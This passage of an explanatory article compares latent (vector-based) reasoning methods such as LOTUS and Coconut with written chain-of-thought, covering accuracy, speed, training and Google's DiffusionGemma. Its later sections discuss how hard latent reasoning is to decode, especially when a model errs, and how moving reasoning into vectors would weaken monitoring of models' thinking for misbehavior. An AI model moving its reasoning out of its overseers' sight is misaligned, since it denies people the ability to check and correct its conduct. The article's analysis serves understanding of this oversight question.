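The earlier method, which combined CODI with SIM-CoT, matched written reasoning in the smallest model but scored nine points lower in the largest. LOTUS stayed within 1.5 points of written reasoning at every size. Without any reasoning, the largest model scored 38.3%. On three other sets of arithmetic problems, LOTUS averaged 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for written reasoning.

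Unlike Coconut on the logic puzzles, the model clearly depends on its loops. When the researchers reduced the number of loops in the finished 3-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell from 70.0% with six to 55.0% with three and 22.7% with one.

### How much time does latent reasoning save?

LOTUS completed the thinking phase in 133 milliseconds, 2.5 times as fast as written reasoning, which took 339. Reading the question and writing the answer took about as long with both methods, so the whole reply was 2.1 times as fast. In another test, where the written solutions used full sentences instead of bare equations, LOTUS was 6.9 times as fast in the thinking phase (141 milliseconds against 964), with almost the same accuracy (68.1% against 68.4%).

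Looping saves time by reducing waiting rather than arithmetic. Six loops over 150 positions take 900 position updates, while a solution written in equations takes only a few dozen tokens. But a graphics chip can update 150 positions almost as fast as one, whereas written tokens have to be generated one after another. Fan and colleagues measured a single request at a time. The advantage would probably be smaller on a busy server, which already fills its chips by combining requests from many users.

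The result also doesn't show that LOTUS could replace the long thinking blocks of reasoning models. Nearly all GSM8K solutions have six steps or fewer, and the model finishes longer ones in ordinary text. Six passes through the network allow a much shorter chain of dependent steps than a thinking block of 2,000 tokens. LOTUS also needs written solutions to learn from, and the experiments covered only mathematics.

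In theory, latent reasoning has a particular advantage on problems that split into parallel parts, such as determining whether a route leads from one town to another on a map of one-way roads. In the first round, a network can find every pair of towns connected by a single road. It can then combine these into routes of up to two roads, then four, then eight, so eleven rounds are enough for routes of up to 1,024 roads. Fan and colleagues cite a proof that looped transformers with extra positions can solve this problem in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the map's size.

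In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain-of-Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), Xu and Sato prove that latent reasoning can make better use of parallel computation, while written reasoning can solve some approximate counting and sampling problems because it picks tokens at random. These proofs show what a model could do with suitable weights. In practice, Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that most Coconut-like methods have failed to outperform written reasoning.

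### Why written reasoning is easier to train

When a model learns from a written solution, every token is known in advance, so the network can process the whole text in one pass and train on all the tokens at once. With Coconut, each latent input after the first depends on the network's previous output, so training has to compute the vectors one at a time. LOTUS avoids most of this delay by updating all its latent positions together.

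Latent thinking is also harder to train with reinforcement learning. GRPO makes the tokens of good rollouts more likely, but a Coconut vector has no probability because the network computes it deterministically. Sixteen rollouts for the same question would contain identical latent thinking and could differ only in the text that follows, so GRPO could not compare better and worse thinking. Developers could add random noise to the vectors, but they would need a formula for the probability of each noisy vector. Sampling written tokens already provides both the variation and the probabilities.

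This may be one reason written thinking became common first. DeepSeek could apply GRPO to a base model that already wrote some useful reasoning. A network with a new feedback connection has no such starting point, because it must first learn to use the vectors the connection carries.

### Can people read latent reasoning?

A latent reasoner's intermediate steps are vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of text. Researchers can still decode these vectors into tokens through the model's output layer. In the 3-billion-parameter LOTUS model, the top token matched the one in the written solution at 70.9% of positions, and the top five included it at 85.8%.

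The vectors were readable because Fan and colleagues trained them with step targets. When they left out those targets, the top token matched at only 9.4% of positions, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.0% to 63.3%. In this experiment, the training that made the vectors readable also improved accuracy.

The vectors sometimes contained more than one solution. Fan and colleagues looked for intermediate numbers that belonged to a valid alternative solution but not to the one in the dataset. About 64% of these numbers appeared among the top five tokens at some position. Unlike a written solution, which has to commit to one number at a time, a vector can give some weight to several.

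Decoding latent reasoning is least reliable when the model is wrong, which is when it would be most useful. From the latent vectors of Coconut and CODI, Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered the expected steps for 71% to 93% of correct answers, but for only 24% to 36% of wrong ones. They searched for known correct solutions, which a model that answered wrongly may not have followed. Someone who monitors a model for mistakes or misconduct doesn't know in advance what to look for. Like written thinking, decoded steps also may not show how the model computed its answer, and LOTUS never uses the decoded words.

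### A thinking block without next-token generation

Latent reasoners work through a problem gradually without writing out their thinking. DiffusionGemma, an open-weights model Google released in June 2026, still writes its thinking as text but produces that text differently. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* explains that the model starts with 256 random placeholder tokens and improves all of them over several passes until they form readable text.

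According to Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide*, the model writes longer texts in blocks of 256 tokens, storing each finished block and taking it into account when writing later ones. A thinking text of 600 tokens would need three blocks. Within a block, each position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones, so the model can revise the 50th token after drafting the 200th. An ordinary language model can only add a correction later in the text.

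DiffusionGemma, which according to The Decoder builds on Google's ordinary Gemma 4 language models, still has a thinking mode. Google describes "configurable reasoning channels" in which the model works step by step before it gives a final answer. A thinking block is therefore a way of dividing up a reply, and a model can learn it whether it generates text one token at a time or by diffusion.

The new procedure is faster but less accurate. In Google's tests, DiffusionGemma produced 1,107 tokens per second, compared with 303 for a Gemma 4 model of the same size, but Gemma 4 scored higher on every quality test, including AIME 2026. According to Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, the speed advantage shrinks on busy cloud servers, where diffusion can cost more.

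### Do deployed models reason in vectors?

Outsiders can check this for models with published weights. DeepSeek-V4 and gpt-oss generate their thinking as tokens, and neither has a connection that returns output vectors to the first layer. The latent reasoners above are research models with at most a few billion parameters.

For closed models, the evidence consists of company statements, which suggest that the models think in written tokens. Outsiders can't verify these statements. In the most relevant one, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A model that passed vectors through hundreds of steps before writing anything would far exceed that limit, though a model that used only a few loops could stay within it.

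The signs that users can see are not enough to confirm a rumor that a closed model reasons latently. Companies also hide and encrypt ordinary written thinking, so a hidden trace is not evidence of latent reasoning. An unusually fast reply could come from a smaller model, better hardware or a shorter chain of thought. Confirmation would require published weights, a technical description of the feedback connection, or a plain statement by the company.

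Companies have reasons both to adopt latent reasoning and to avoid it. Long thinking blocks are slow and expensive, so even doubling the speed would be valuable. But OpenAI monitors its models' written thinking for misbehavior, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite other researchers' call to keep reasoning readable for this purpose. A company that switched to vectors would also lose the text it summarizes for users, unless it trained the vectors to decode into words, as LOTUS does.
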